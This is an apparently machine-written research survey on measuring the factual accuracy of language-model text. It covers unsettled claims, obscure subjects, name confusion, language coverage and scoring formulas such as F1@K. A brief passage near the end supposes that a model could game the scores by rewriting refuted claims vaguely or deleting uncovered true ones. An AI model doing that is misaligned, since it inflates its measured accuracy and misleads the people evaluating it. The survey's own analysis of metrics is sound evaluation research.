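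The scientific database study tested reading and searching separately. To test reading, it gave the same model different versions of the papers found for 200 claims. The model agreed with the databases 65% of the time when it read abstracts, 70% when it read full texts, and 77% when it read a list of relevant facts extracted from the papers. To test searching, the study compared ways of deciding when to stop. Agreement was 65% when the system was told to use all four available rounds, and 77% when a small program trained to judge whether the evidence was sufficient decided when to stop.

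Repeating the cardiology process found more errors, but the low figure for a single run is partly due to how the study counted them. Each run appears to have started with a newly written answer, so an error counted as missed in one run may not have been in that run's answer. Using a second judge can direct expert attention with fewer resources. In the cardiology sample, 27% of the accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2% of the other accepted claims.

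### When experts disagree

Experts disagree about some claims even after checking them. In *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians compared summaries of patients' care with the patients' records. They agreed on 88.5% of the atomic claims that a language model had written, but on only 34.0% of those that at least one clinician marked *not supported*. Agreement measured this way tends to be lower for rare verdicts, because a single slip counts as a disagreement. Even so, when a clinician rejected a claim, a colleague usually gave a different verdict.

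In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), three meteorologists labelled the same 100 claims from weather reports as supported, refuted or neutral. Each pair agreed on only 46% to 57% of the claims. One of the language models tested as a judge agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other. Because the experts disagreed so often, a judge's agreement with any one of them would be a poor measure of its ability.

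Sometimes experts disagree about whether the evidence is relevant. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts assessed five medical claims using the same abstracts. Their agreement remained low even after they had helped to improve the instructions over several rounds. In 20 of the 25 judgements, the expert found no relevant abstracts. All five experts agreed on this for three of the claims, but they split on the other two, finding nothing relevant in five of the ten judgements.

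Disagreement about news claims can come from the standard of proof. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had fact-checking specialists label about 300 claims from AI answers about politics and current events. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.39. On separate samples, experts reached 0.72 when judging whether answers were politically neutral and 0.83 when classifying the sources that answers cited. Surprisingly, experts agreed more about neutrality than about truth, but they had a detailed procedure for judging neutrality.

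Most disagreements about whether a claim was true were about how strictly to read it. One example was the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could find the same speeches and still disagree about whether they represent most states, or whether a call for reform amounts to saying the Council lacks legitimacy. Experts were supposed to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and true otherwise, even if it was ambiguous.

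The automated judge in *NewsBench* was stricter than the experts. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had labelled false and the experts had labelled true. In 60% of these cases, they found that the judge was right or had identified a real ambiguity or problem with the evidence. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. These verdicts would have counted as mistakes under the experts' labels, so a low agreement rate can partly reflect lenient labels.

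In some fields, experts have no agreed method for reaching an answer. Life-cycle assessment estimates the environmental effects of a product from its raw materials to its disposal. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates for bioenergy that range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule. The result depends on which processes analysts include and what they assume about the soil. Seventeen practitioners reviewed 168 AI answers on life-cycle assessment and judged that 37% contained inaccurate or misleading information, but a practitioner with different assumptions might object to different answers.

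When an answer gives a figure for bioenergy without stating its assumptions, the judge has no single correct value to compare it with. If the answer states which processes and soil effects it includes, an expert can check whether the figure follows from them, though experts may still disagree about whether those choices suit the question.

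## What happens when a claim concerns something obscure?

A search finds sources on the claim about the bridge's steel but none on the claim about Agnes Dallow. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% to 16% as the people it described became more obscure. Those figures are for an early version of ChatGPT, but newer studies show the same pattern.

ChatGPT's FActScore falls for obscure people for two reasons. ChatGPT had less text about them to learn from, so it made more mistakes. Wikipedia also contains less about them, so it supports fewer of the true claims. FActScore cannot separate the two causes, because its *Not-supported* label covers both false claims and true claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

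Min and colleagues also used Wikipedia to measure fame, scoring each person by the larger of two numbers, their mentions in Wikipedia and the views of their page. They called people with a score below 100 "very rare" and those with 100,000 or more "very frequent". People with few mentions and few readers probably have short articles, so the rarest group likely had the least evidence. Everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia page, which leaves out anyone as obscure as Dallow.

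To see how much Wikipedia's gaps mattered, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about rare people. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that appears in Google Books but not in Wikipedia. Counting a tenth of the unsupported claims as supported would raise a score of 16% to about 24%, so these gaps seem to explain only a small part of the fall in scores. But the sample is small, and the rest of the web also has less information about obscure people.

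PerplexityAI could use a search engine, but its score also fell by about half from the best-known people to the least known.

Researchers have no agreed definition of a long-tail entity. *TailNLG* (2026) counts the statements about each entity in Wikidata, a database of structured facts, and sets a cut-off for each category. Entities below the cut-off, such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel, are long-tail, while London is above it. Language models were more uncertain when processing long-tail entities. This is evidence for the first cause, and it doesn't depend on a judge finding support for a claim.

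### An encyclopedia written from memory

Saeed and Razniewski let models choose their own subjects for LLMpedia. A fixed set of questions covers only what its designers thought to ask, and designers rarely think of obscure things. The procedure was as follows:

1. A model wrote an encyclopedia article about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who headed a US research office during the Second World War. It worked from memory, without a search, and marked names in the text as links.
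2. The program discarded links to general terms such as "engineer" and merged different names for the same thing, such as "Germany" and "Deutschland".
3. The model wrote an article about each remaining subject, and the program followed the links in those articles in the same way.

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated about a million articles, all within six links of Bush. Saeed and Razniewski then checked a sample by having a second model, GPT-4.1-nano, extract up to ten claims from each article and compare them with the full Wikipedia article on the subject.

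| Links from Bush | Subjects sampled | Subjects found in Wikipedia | Supported claims | Refuted claims | Unsettled claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 200 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 200 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 200 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 200 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The first row covers only ten articles, so the drop from 94.0% is less certain than the drop from 84.6% at the second step. The number of links is also an imperfect measure of obscurity, since a famous subject can be several links away from Bush. On average, though, Wikipedia covers fewer of the subjects at each successive step.

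The last three columns leave out subjects without a Wikipedia article, which make up nearly half the sample at the sixth step, so the table understates the decline in support. If claims about those subjects counted as unsettled, Wikipedia would support about 78% of all claims at the second step and 29% at the sixth.

A model may make many false claims even if few are refuted. The judge can refute a claim only if the article contains something that conflicts with it, and an article with little information conflicts with very little. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that GPT-5-mini does not make more false claims as it moves away from Bush, and that the evidence does not cover all of the model's knowledge. They are more cautious in a later description of the LLMpedia website, where they write that unsettled claims could be real knowledge or plausible inventions, and that some of the subjects may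 not exist. If a model made up a bookkeeper and wrote an article about her, Wikipedia would have as little about her as it has about Dallow.

### Changing the source

In a random sample of 1,000 LLMpedia articles, Wikipedia covered 56.7% of the subjects. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims in the articles on those subjects, refuted 1.2%, and neither supported nor refuted 30.5%.

To check the other 433 subjects, Saeed and Razniewski searched the web using a list of 133 trusted domains, including encyclopedias, government sites, universities, academic publishers and news organisations. They blocked Wikipedia and used up to three pages per subject. They found usable evidence for 311 subjects, which supported 57.6% of the claims about them, refuted 0.6% and left 41.8% unsettled. These figures exclude the remaining 122 subjects, for which they found no usable evidence.

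GPT-5-mini scored 57.6% on subjects missing from Wikipedia, which were checked against web pages, and 68.4% on subjects checked against Wikipedia. Much of this gap seems to come from the difference in source rather than from less accurate writing about the missing subjects. When Saeed and Razniewski ran the web check on the full random sample, including subjects that Wikipedia covers, the result was 56.5%, about the same as for the missing subjects. However, the comparison leaves out subjects with no usable web pages, and GPT-5-mini may know least about those.

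The choice of evidence source can greatly affect how many claims are supported. In an article GPT-5-mini wrote about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and left six unsettled. The trusted web pages then supported five of those six. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* likewise found that the choice of evidence source changed scores more than any of the five training methods it compared.

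Checking different models against the same source shows the effect of the first cause, what the model knows. Saeed and Razniewski compared GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, using 120,000 articles from each. All three models started from Bush, but only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections. In a sample of 1,000 of these shared subjects, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 85.8% of DeepSeek's and 79.1% of Llama's. Because the source was the same, these differences must come from what the models wrote, apart from any errors by the judge.

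The three models' scores fell to 78.6%, 77.6% and 64.5% in a separate sample drawn from each model's own subjects. The share of subjects covered by Wikipedia also fell, from 94% to between 70.6% and 72.4%. Both causes may contribute to this second difference, and the study provides no way to tell how much each contributes.

### How a judge treats thin evidence

The judge's instructions also affect how an obscure claim scores. Saeed and Razniewski's instructions said that missing evidence must never lead to a *refuted* verdict. If the judge returned *refuted* with an explanation that the evidence "does not mention" the claim, the program changed the verdict to *insufficient*. It changed 2.3% of the initial *refuted* verdicts.

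*PolitNuggets* (2026), a benchmark about little-known politicians, gives its judge almost the opposite instruction, which is to pick *likely true* when the evidence is thin or ambiguous. The judge's other options are *true*, *uncertain* and *false*.

Suppose a model claims that a woman named Dallow kept the accounts of a sick fund at the Forth Bridge. A search finds a page that lists "A. Dallow" among the fund's officers but doesn't mention accounts. Under LLMpedia's rule, the claim is unsettled because the page only partially addresses it. Under the *PolitNuggets* rule, it is likely true. FActScore's annotators would have marked it *Not-supported*. If *likely true* earns credit, the same claim and page count for the model in one evaluation and against it in another. Such cases are more common with obscure subjects, so the choice of rule affects scores on those subjects most.

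### People who share a name

Evaluators can also find plenty of evidence about the wrong person. When asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, the language model Llama 2 described a man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the death year of a man in American football. No such man existed, but Chiang and Lee (2024) point out in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, so its FActScore is 100%.

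The error arises because FActScore checks each claim separately. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is true of one man and false of the other, and the claim doesn't show which one the paragraph refers to. Replacing "he" with the full name, as many evaluators do, doesn't help when two people have that name.

Chiang and Lee's metric, D-FActScore, keeps the claims about one apparent person together. It first groups claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the person in the knowledge source who best matches each group and checks the whole group against that person's page alone. If *A<sub>y,i</sub>* is the *i*-th of *N* groups and *C<sub>i</sub>*\* is the page matched to it, the score is

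$$\text{D-FS}(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a\in A_{y,i}}\mathbb{1}[C_i^{*}\text{ supports }a]$$

Suppose a paragraph about Dick Hanley makes ten claims, six true only of the swimmer and four true only of the other man. FActScore gives it 100%. D-FActScore puts all ten claims in one group, matches the group to the swimmer and gives it 60%. If the paragraph had clearly introduced two men called Dick Hanley, the claims would form two groups and D-FActScore would also give it 100%.

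To test the metric, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people in Wikipedia (4.6 on average). They gave language models five Wikipedia passages for each name and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see in the text | People the text described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
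| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 (13 billion parameters) | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama ranks above Tulu on FActScore but below it on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee read the biographies and found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, so each of its claims was supported, but poor at distinguishing people with the same name. In one biography of the explorer John Hemming, a model added the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. The biography scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

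GPT-3.5 groups the claims in the automatic version, and ChatGPT checks them. The automatic version ranks the models in the same order as the annotators but is more lenient, giving Llama 86.4% where the annotators gave it 78.4%. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the weakness in FActScore does not depend on which model wrote the text.

D-FActScore works best when the source has a separate page for each person, as Wikipedia does. For people without one, the evaluator must first establish which pages describe the same person. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student with a LinkedIn profile and a list of papers on another site. Obscure people often leave too few details to show that two such pages belong to the same person.

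LLMpedia has a similar weakness. If two articles link to different places called Dresden, in Germany and the United States, the program treats them as one subject. It also searches for evidence by name alone, so it could check claims about the American town against an article about the German city. The judge would then leave true claims unsettled or even refute them. The same could happen to claims about a little-known person who shares a name with someone famous.

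### Company facts in African markets

Mistaken identity was also the main problem in a study of business information. For *Attribute or Abstain*, Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed (2026) wrote 150 queries about companies in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Senegal and Mozambique. Public information on such companies is often sparse because many company websites are out of date or block automated access, and company registers are only partly online. Some queries asked for companies of a certain kind, while 66 asked for details of a named company, such as its city, website and operating status. Twenty-four of the named companies were fictitious, and for these the right response was to give no details.

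Three systems answered, all using the same language model. One searched stored web pages by keyword, another searched the web, and both answered from their top five results. The third, Konexium, is a multi-step research agent. Each system had to cite a page for every detail, and an AI judge compared each detail with the cited page.

When the judge couldn't open a cited page, Gibba and colleagues left the claim out of the precision score and reported the share of such claims separately, to avoid rewarding or punishing a system for citing sites that block automated access. The exclusion made little difference here because it affected only about 2% of Konexium's claims and almost none of the other systems'. Counting these claims as errors would lower Konexium's precision per claim from 39% to about 38%. The exclusion would matter more in a market where more sites block access, because a system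 could cite unreachable pages without losing points.

Gibba and colleagues also had to decide which details a system could have found. There were 252 details, six for each of the 42 real companies. They gave the task to a search agent and independently checked the pages it cited, but this left about a quarter of the details unsettled. They then added pages that the three systems had cited, if the judge had found support there and the program had confirmed the quotation. This left 198 details that were answerable, 32 that were not, and 22 (about 9%) that were still unsettled and were left out.

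Of the 198 answerable details, 55 rely on pages from the systems under test. The extra searching found answers for many details that had seemed unanswerable, but it made the evidence somewhat less independent of those systems. A detail still counts as unanswerable if no search found it, even if it appears on a page that nobody reached.

The cited page supported about 98% of the two simpler systems' claims, and neither system gave details for any fictitious company. The keyword system found 78% of the answerable details for Kenyan companies but only 31% for Ghanaian ones, a difference that reflects what its stored pages contained. So thin sources mainly reduced how much these systems answered. LLMpedia's models wrote without sources to limit them, so thin coverage led to unsettled claims instead.

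Konexium never answered correctly about a named company. When asked whether a company was operating, it often returned details of other firms, mostly consultancies and company-registration services. It named 17 such firms when asked about one fictitious agricultural company. The judge marked these claims as concerning the wrong company, even when the cited page supported every detail. The simpler systems occasionally confused companies too. For example, one answer about "Dana Pharmaceuticals" cited a list naming Dana Drugs Limited.

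Two human annotators checked 102 of the judge's labels, but they marked many of the wrong-company claims as supported because the cited page did describe the other firm. For Konexium's claims in this sample, precision was 97% by their labels and 50% by the judge's. FActScore and D-FActScore differ in the same way, depending on whether the evaluator keeps track of who the question was about. The annotators also mislabelled two of five test items, so the judge has no human validation, although a second AI judge agreed with it almost completely. Konexium's founder is the first author, but his system came last, so a conflict of interest is unlikely to explain the result.

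### Whose facts score lower

Written evidence is spread very unevenly across languages. *FactNet* (2026) draws evidence from Wikidata and Wikipedia in 316 languages. Of that evidence, 84.3% comes from the 71 languages with at least 100,000 Wikipedia articles, and 2.9% comes from the 151 languages with fewer than 10,000. A judge is much less likely to receive evidence for a fact recorded only in one of those smaller languages.

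In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how FActScore's error depends on the reference articles it uses. They took 157 people whose biographies human annotators had already scored, and replaced the English Wikipedia articles about them with articles translated from other languages. The error was close to zero with English Wikipedia, fairly low with French, Spanish and German, and higher with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic. Shorter articles produced larger errors, probably because they support fewer of the true claims.

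This test may understate the problem, because all 157 people were in English Wikipedia. Shafayat and colleagues note that many local politicians are not. A model could write an accurate biography of a district councillor in Bangladesh and get no credit for it, because the source has no page about the councillor.

Checking each answer against the Wikipedia of its own language also makes the score depend on that Wikipedia's coverage, which varies between languages. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) warns of this, and also that its method assumes the judge works equally well in every language, though it does not. A low score in Bengali can therefore come from the model, a short article or a judge that reads Bengali poorly.

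Models are probably less accurate about some regions than others. Shafayat and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write biographies of the national leaders of 2015 in nine languages and checked them against English Wikipedia. The biographies were more accurate for leaders from North America and Europe, whichever language the models wrote in. Gaps in English Wikipedia could explain the difference, since it may cover Western leaders more fully, but this explanation is weaker than it would be for local politicians because national leaders are well documented.

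LLMpedia reports a similar contrast between topics. For DeepSeek's articles on the US civil rights movement, Wikipedia covered 83.0% of the subjects and left 17.4% of the claims unsettled. For its articles on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the figures were 70.3% and 24.8%. The refuted share was 2.3% for both topics. Wikipedia confirmed a smaller share of the claims about Southeast Asia, but that alone does not show that DeepSeek was less accurate on that topic.

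Searching the web does not automatically correct the imbalance. Almost all of LLMpedia's 133 trusted domains are American, British or European, and its list of news organisations includes none from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The program gives each site a quality score out of 100 and reads full pages only from sites that score at least 60. Unlisted sites ending in .edu, .gov or .org get 70, and other unlisted sites get 35. A leading Kenyan newspaper with a commercial address would therefore get the same score as an unlisted gossip site, and its full pages would not be read. The rule keeps out unreliable pages but also excludes much of the local reporting on subjects that Wikipedia already covers poorly.

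Combining sources can help. When Shafayat and colleagues merged articles from several Asian-language Wikipedias, the error fell to about 20 percentage points, lower than with any one of those Wikipedias alone. Merging articles from the European-language Wikipedias, or from all the non-English ones, brought the error close to zero. Merging can't help when a person has only one short article in one language.

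## How much does the score change when unsettled claims are dropped or counted as errors?

When a judge leaves a claim unsettled, an evaluator can count it as an error or drop it. For one set of 320 hand-labelled claims, counting unsettled claims as errors gives a score of 55% and dropping them gives 95%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how many of the unsettled claims are true.

### How far each score is from the truth

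Suppose a judge checks *N* claims and finds *S* supported, *R* refuted and *U* unsettled, so that *N* = *S* + *R* + *U*. The strict score *A*, the decided-only score *D* and the unsettled share *u* are

$$A=\frac{S}{N},\qquad D=\frac{S}{S+R},\qquad u=\frac{U}{N}$$

It follows that *A* = (1 − *u*)*D*, so the decided-only score is never lower than the strict score, and the gap between them is *uD*.

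Now suppose that every verdict is correct, so that all supported claims are true and all refuted claims are false. If *t* is the truth rate of the unsettled claims, the share of checked claims that are true is

$$T=A+ut$$

Subtracting *T* from each score gives its error:

$$A-T=-ut$$

$$D-T=D-(1-u)D-ut=u(D-t)$$

The strict score is never too high, but it is too low if any unsettled claim is true. The decided-only score is too high if the unsettled claims are true less often than the decided ones, and too low if they are true more often.

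Dropping unsettled claims is more accurate than counting them as errors exactly when *t* > *D*/2. This is because dropping gives the smaller error when *D* and *t* differ by less than *t*, which is always true if *t* is at least as large as *D*, and otherwise requires *D* − *t* < *t*. The unsettled share affects the size of both errors but not which is larger.

Because *D* cannot exceed 100%, this threshold cannot exceed 50%. An evaluator that expects more than half of the unsettled claims to be true can therefore expect a more accurate score from dropping them than from counting them as errors, whatever the other counts are.

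For the four verifiable claims about the Forth Bridge, the strict score was 25% and the decided-only score was 50%. Of the two unsettled claims, the one about Agnes Dallow is true by assumption. If the steel claim is false, half of the unsettled claims are true, *T* is 50%, and the decided-only score matches it. If the steel claim is true, *T* is 75%, so the strict score is 50 percentage points too low and the decided-only score is 25 points too low.

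### VeriScore's 320 claims

Song and colleagues labelled claims by hand to find out how often the evidence settles them, and to choose a judge for VeriScore. They sampled 320 claims that GPT-4 had extracted from models' answers to eight kinds of prompt, including biographies, history questions and story ideas. Annotators saw each claim with up to ten Google results. They decided whether each result supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, then gave an overall verdict on the claim.

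Three annotators all labelled the same 50 claims and divided the other 270 among themselves. All three agreed on 41 of the shared claims, and two of the three agreed on another seven (Fleiss kappa 0.73). If no two annotators agreed, the claim counted as inconclusive. Most of the 320 verdicts therefore come from a single annotator, but the agreement on the shared claims suggests that a second annotator would usually have given the same verdict.

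The annotators found 176 claims supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive. For 128 of the inconclusive claims, some part of the claim had no evidence for or against it. For the other seven, the results contained evidence on both sides.

Song and colleagues had only nine contradicted claims, so they merged *contradicted* and *inconclusive* into *unsupported*. They also tested four language models as judges, with prompts that offered either two or three verdicts. Three of the models matched the annotators better with two verdicts, but GPT-4o did better with three, and merging its labels afterward gave the best result overall.

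Because of the merger, VeriScore reports strict scores, and a reader cannot recover the decided-only score from them. VeriFastScore (Rajendhran et al.) has the same limitation because it also uses *unsupported* for both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it cannot verify.

### JSFactCheckBench's 1,738 claims

Niwa and colleagues kept the verdicts separate in JSFactCheckBench, their Japanese benchmark. They built it as follows:

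1. They sampled 85 questions about misleading information and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven language models.
2. A language model split the 170 answers into atomic claims and wrote a search query for each claim.
3. A program ran the searches and kept up to ten pages per claim. It accepted only pages from a list of 1,397 internet domains, which included government bodies, universities, news organisations and listed companies.
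4. Three professional annotators read the pages and labelled every claim.

If one annotator found that a page supported or refuted a claim and another found too little information, the "supported" or "refuted" verdict was kept. If the annotators disagreed about whether a claim was supported or refuted, the majority decided. Labelling cost about $7.50 per claim.

929 claims were supported, 250 were refuted and 559 had not enough information. Another 175 were *unevaluable*, for example value judgements or a model's remarks about what it could not discuss. Leaving these out gives 1,738 claims and a strict score of 53.5%. Counting them as errors would lower the strict score to 48.6% without changing the decided-only score.

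The unsettled labels rarely came from searches that found no pages. Annotators had an average of 9.4 pages per claim, and only two of the 1,913 claims had none. The guidelines include an unsettled claim that Ohtani, a baseball player, was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994, where a page can confirm the date without mentioning the time.

Some of these unsettled claims may have had clear evidence that the annotators never saw. The search skipped PDF files, and government statistics and company reports often appear only in that format. Annotators also could not follow links or use pages that required payment or a login.

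### Comparing the two sets

The two sets have almost the same strict score but very different decided-only scores.

| | VeriScore's claims | JSFactCheckBench |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 929 |
| Refuted | 9 | 250 |
| Unsettled | 135 | 559 |
| Unsettled share (*u*) | 42.2% | 32.2% |
| Strict score (*A*) | 55.0% | 53.5% |
| Decided-only score (*D*) | 95.1% | 78.8% |
| Dropping is more accurate if *t* exceeds | 47.6% | 39.4% |

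The next table gives the error of each score, in percentage points, for three possible values of *t*.

| Share of unsettled claims that are true (*t*) | VeriScore's claims: true share (*T*) | Error of *A* | Error of *D* | JSFactCheckBench: true share (*T*) | Error of *A* | Error of *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63.4% | −8.4 | +31.7 | 59.9% | −6.4 | +18.9 |
| 50% | 76.1% | −21.1 | +19.0 | 69.5% | −16.1 | +9.3 |
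| 80% | 88.8% | −33.8 | +6.4 | 79.2% | −25.7 | −0.4 |

If half of the unsettled claims in VeriScore's set are true, dropping them makes the score about 20 points too high, and counting them as errors makes it about 20 points too low. Choosing the better rule would hardly reduce the inaccuracy, because so many claims are unsettled.

The unsettled shares of the two sets do not show which models wrote more uncheckable claims, because the claims were annotated differently. VeriScore's annotators read short search snippets, while JSFactCheckBench's read whole pages. A claim in JSFactCheckBench was also settled if any one of three annotators found evidence, whereas a single annotator labelled most of VeriScore's claims. Both differences would tend to leave fewer claims unsettled in JSFactCheckBench.

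A score based only on decided claims is easy to misread as a score for all claims. Niwa and colleagues report that 21% of the decided claims are refuted, and conclude that roughly one in five verifiable claims in the answers is incorrect. That holds only if the unsettled claims are true about as often as the decided ones, or about 79% of the time. If only half of the unsettled claims were true, about 30% of the 1,738 claims would be false.

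### Where refuted ends and unsettled begins

Relabeling a claim from *unsettled* to *refuted* leaves the strict score unchanged but lowers the decided-only score. In VeriScore's set, relabeling 20 of the 135 inconclusive claims this way would reduce the decided-only score from 95.1% to 85.9%. Annotators labeled only nine claims as contradicted, so a small change in how they use that label has a large effect on the decided-only score.

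The label definitions alone could change the score. VeriScore's definitions overlap for claims with one contradicted part and one unmentioned part. *DeepFact* gives precedence to contradiction, so these claims count as errors and lower the score on decided claims. The opposite rule would treat them as unsettled and leave them out of that score.

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* uses a verdict scheme that puts the burden of proof on the claim. A judge can answer *refute* either because the evidence contradicts the claim or because support is substantively absent. The verdict therefore means that the evidence doesn't justify accepting the claim, which may still be true. A decided-only score based on these verdicts would count some claims that merely lack support as errors, so it would be closer to the strict score.

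A formula can also leave unclear which rule an evaluator uses. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a strict score, because it describes precision as the proportion of an answer's facts that an external source supports, so unsettled facts count as not supported. Without that description, its formula could be mistaken for the decided-only score, since it includes only the numbers of supported and not-supported facts.

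Mistakes about whether a claim is supported affect both scores. As a rough illustration, suppose that 3% of VeriScore's acceptances and 35% of its rejections are wrong, as in the human audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. Correcting these mistakes would raise a strict score of 55% to about 69% (0.97 × 55 + 0.35 × 45), because the evidence did support many of the rejected claims. The share of claims that are true would be higher still if the search failed to find support for some true claims.

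### When the two scores rank models differently

Dropping unsettled claims can rank models differently from counting them as errors, as two hypothetical models with 100 claims each show. Both rules would be fairly harmless if they ranked models in the same order.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 60 | 75 |
| Refuted | 5 | 15 |
| Unsettled | 35 | 10 |
| Strict score | 60% | 75% |
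| Decided-only score | 92.3% | 83.3% |

Model 2 has the higher strict score because the evidence supports more of its claims. Model 1 has the higher decided-only score because the evidence refutes fewer of them. If the unsettled claims of both models have the same truth rate, the true shares are

$$T_1=0.60+0.35t,\qquad T_2=0.75+0.10t$$

Model 1 is more truthful only if 0.25*t* exceeds 0.15, so *t* must exceed 0.6.

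The share of unsettled claims that are true may also differ between the models. If all of model 2's unsettled claims are false, model 1 is more truthful once 43% of its unsettled claims are true. If all of model 2's are true, model 1 needs 71%. If model 1's share is between 43% and 71%, the ranking depends on model 2's share.

The rule *t* > *D*/2 identifies the more accurate score for each model separately, but that score can still rank the models in the wrong order. If *t* is 0.5 for both models, the true shares are 77.5% for model 1 and 80% for model 2. The decided-only score is closer to the truth than the strict score for both, with errors of 14.8 and 3.3 points compared with 17.5 and 5. Yet it ranks model 1 first, because it overstates model 1's accuracy by much more.

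A similar reversal appears in JSFactCheckBench, where Niwa and colleagues also labelled each claim by its importance to the question. Of the claims that directly answer the question, 250 are supported, 70 refuted and 140 unsettled. Of the irrelevant claims, 54 are supported, eight refuted and 74 unsettled. The direct answers have the higher strict score (54.3% compared with 39.7%), but the irrelevant claims have the higher decided-only score (87.1% compared with 78.1%). If the same share *t* of unsettled claims is true in both groups, the irrelevant claims are more accurate only when *t* exceeds about 0.61. Eight refuted claims are too few to measure the irrelevant group's accuracy precisely, but the example shows that ordinary data can produce a reversal.

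A model can also exploit either rule. The decided-only rule rewards vagueness. If model 2 rewrites ten of its refuted claims so vaguely that the judge leaves them unsettled, its decided-only score rises from 83.3% to 93.8%, overtaking model 1, while its strict score stays at 75%. The strict rule discourages true statements that the source does not cover, because model 1 can raise its score from 60% to 92.3% by deleting all 35 unsettled claims, even if every one is true.

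Changing the knowledge source can change how methods rank, even when the scoring rule stays the same. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* rechecked claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Strict scores fell by about 20 points for the training methods that produced long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

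Decided-only scores can be much less sensitive than strict scores to the source used for checking. On LLMpedia's random sample, Saeed and Razniewski found a decided-only score of 97.1% with Wikipedia and 97.7% with trusted web pages, although the strict score was about 12 points lower with the web pages. The similar decided-only scores are not evidence that 97% of all the claims are true, because about a third or more of the claims were undecided with each source.

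### Adding a target for length with F1@K

Like FActScore, the strict and decided-only scores measure precision and ignore omissions. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which evaluates explanations of motor-racing strategy, points out that a model can get a perfect precision score by stating a single safe fact. Under the decided-only rule, the model could add any number of unsettled claims and still score 100%.

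To measure what an answer leaves out, an evaluator needs a list of what it should contain. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* can make such a list because it has complete data on the events that matter in each case. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) supplies the list to the model. In one version of its task, the model receives a set of claims and must write a text that includes all of them and no others. Precision is the share of the text's claims that the list supports, and recall is the share of the list that appears in the text.

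The strict rule is exactly right for that task because the model was told to add nothing, so any claim the list does not support is an error even if it is true. The rule is an approximation only when an evaluator uses it to estimate truth.

Open questions have no complete list of facts against which to measure recall, so VeriScore's F1@K, which Song and colleagues adopted from SAFE, uses a target of *K* supported claims instead. Recall is the number of supported claims, *S*, divided by *K* and capped at 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so an answer needs both accuracy and detail to score well.

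For answers with no more than *K* supported claims, the strict version simplifies to

$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{N+K}$$

Dropping unsettled claims replaces *N* with *S* + *R*.

Suppose an answer has 12 supported claims, eight unsettled ones and none refuted, and *K* is 20. If the evaluator counts the unsettled claims as errors, precision and recall are both 12/20, so F1@K is 0.60. If the evaluator drops them, precision rises to 1 and F1@K to 0.75. Precision gains 40 points but F1@K gains only 15, because recall is still measured against the target of 20 claims and stays at 0.60.

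Dropping unsettled claims instead of counting them as errors raises F1@K more for models that write long answers than for models that write short ones. An answer with three supported claims and two unsettled ones scores 0.24 if the unsettled claims count as errors and 0.26 if they are dropped. For an answer with 30 supported claims and 20 unsettled ones, the scores are 0.75 and 1. In both answers, 60% of the claims are supported.

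### Where K comes from

VeriScore's *K* is the median number of claims per answer across all the models being compared, so a model's target depends on which other models are included. Song and colleagues got a *K* of 26 for biographies and 11 for ShareGPT conversations. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that changing the set of models changed the F1@K of identical answers by more than 0.1.

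*K* counts all extracted claims, including unsettled ones, so an evaluator that drops unsettled claims has to decide whether to drop them from *K* too. Suppose the typical answer has 20 claims, eight of them unsettled. If the evaluator removes the unsettled claims before finding the median, *K* falls from 20 to 12. The answer with 12 supported claims then has perfect recall as well as perfect precision, and its F1@K rises from 0.75 to 1.

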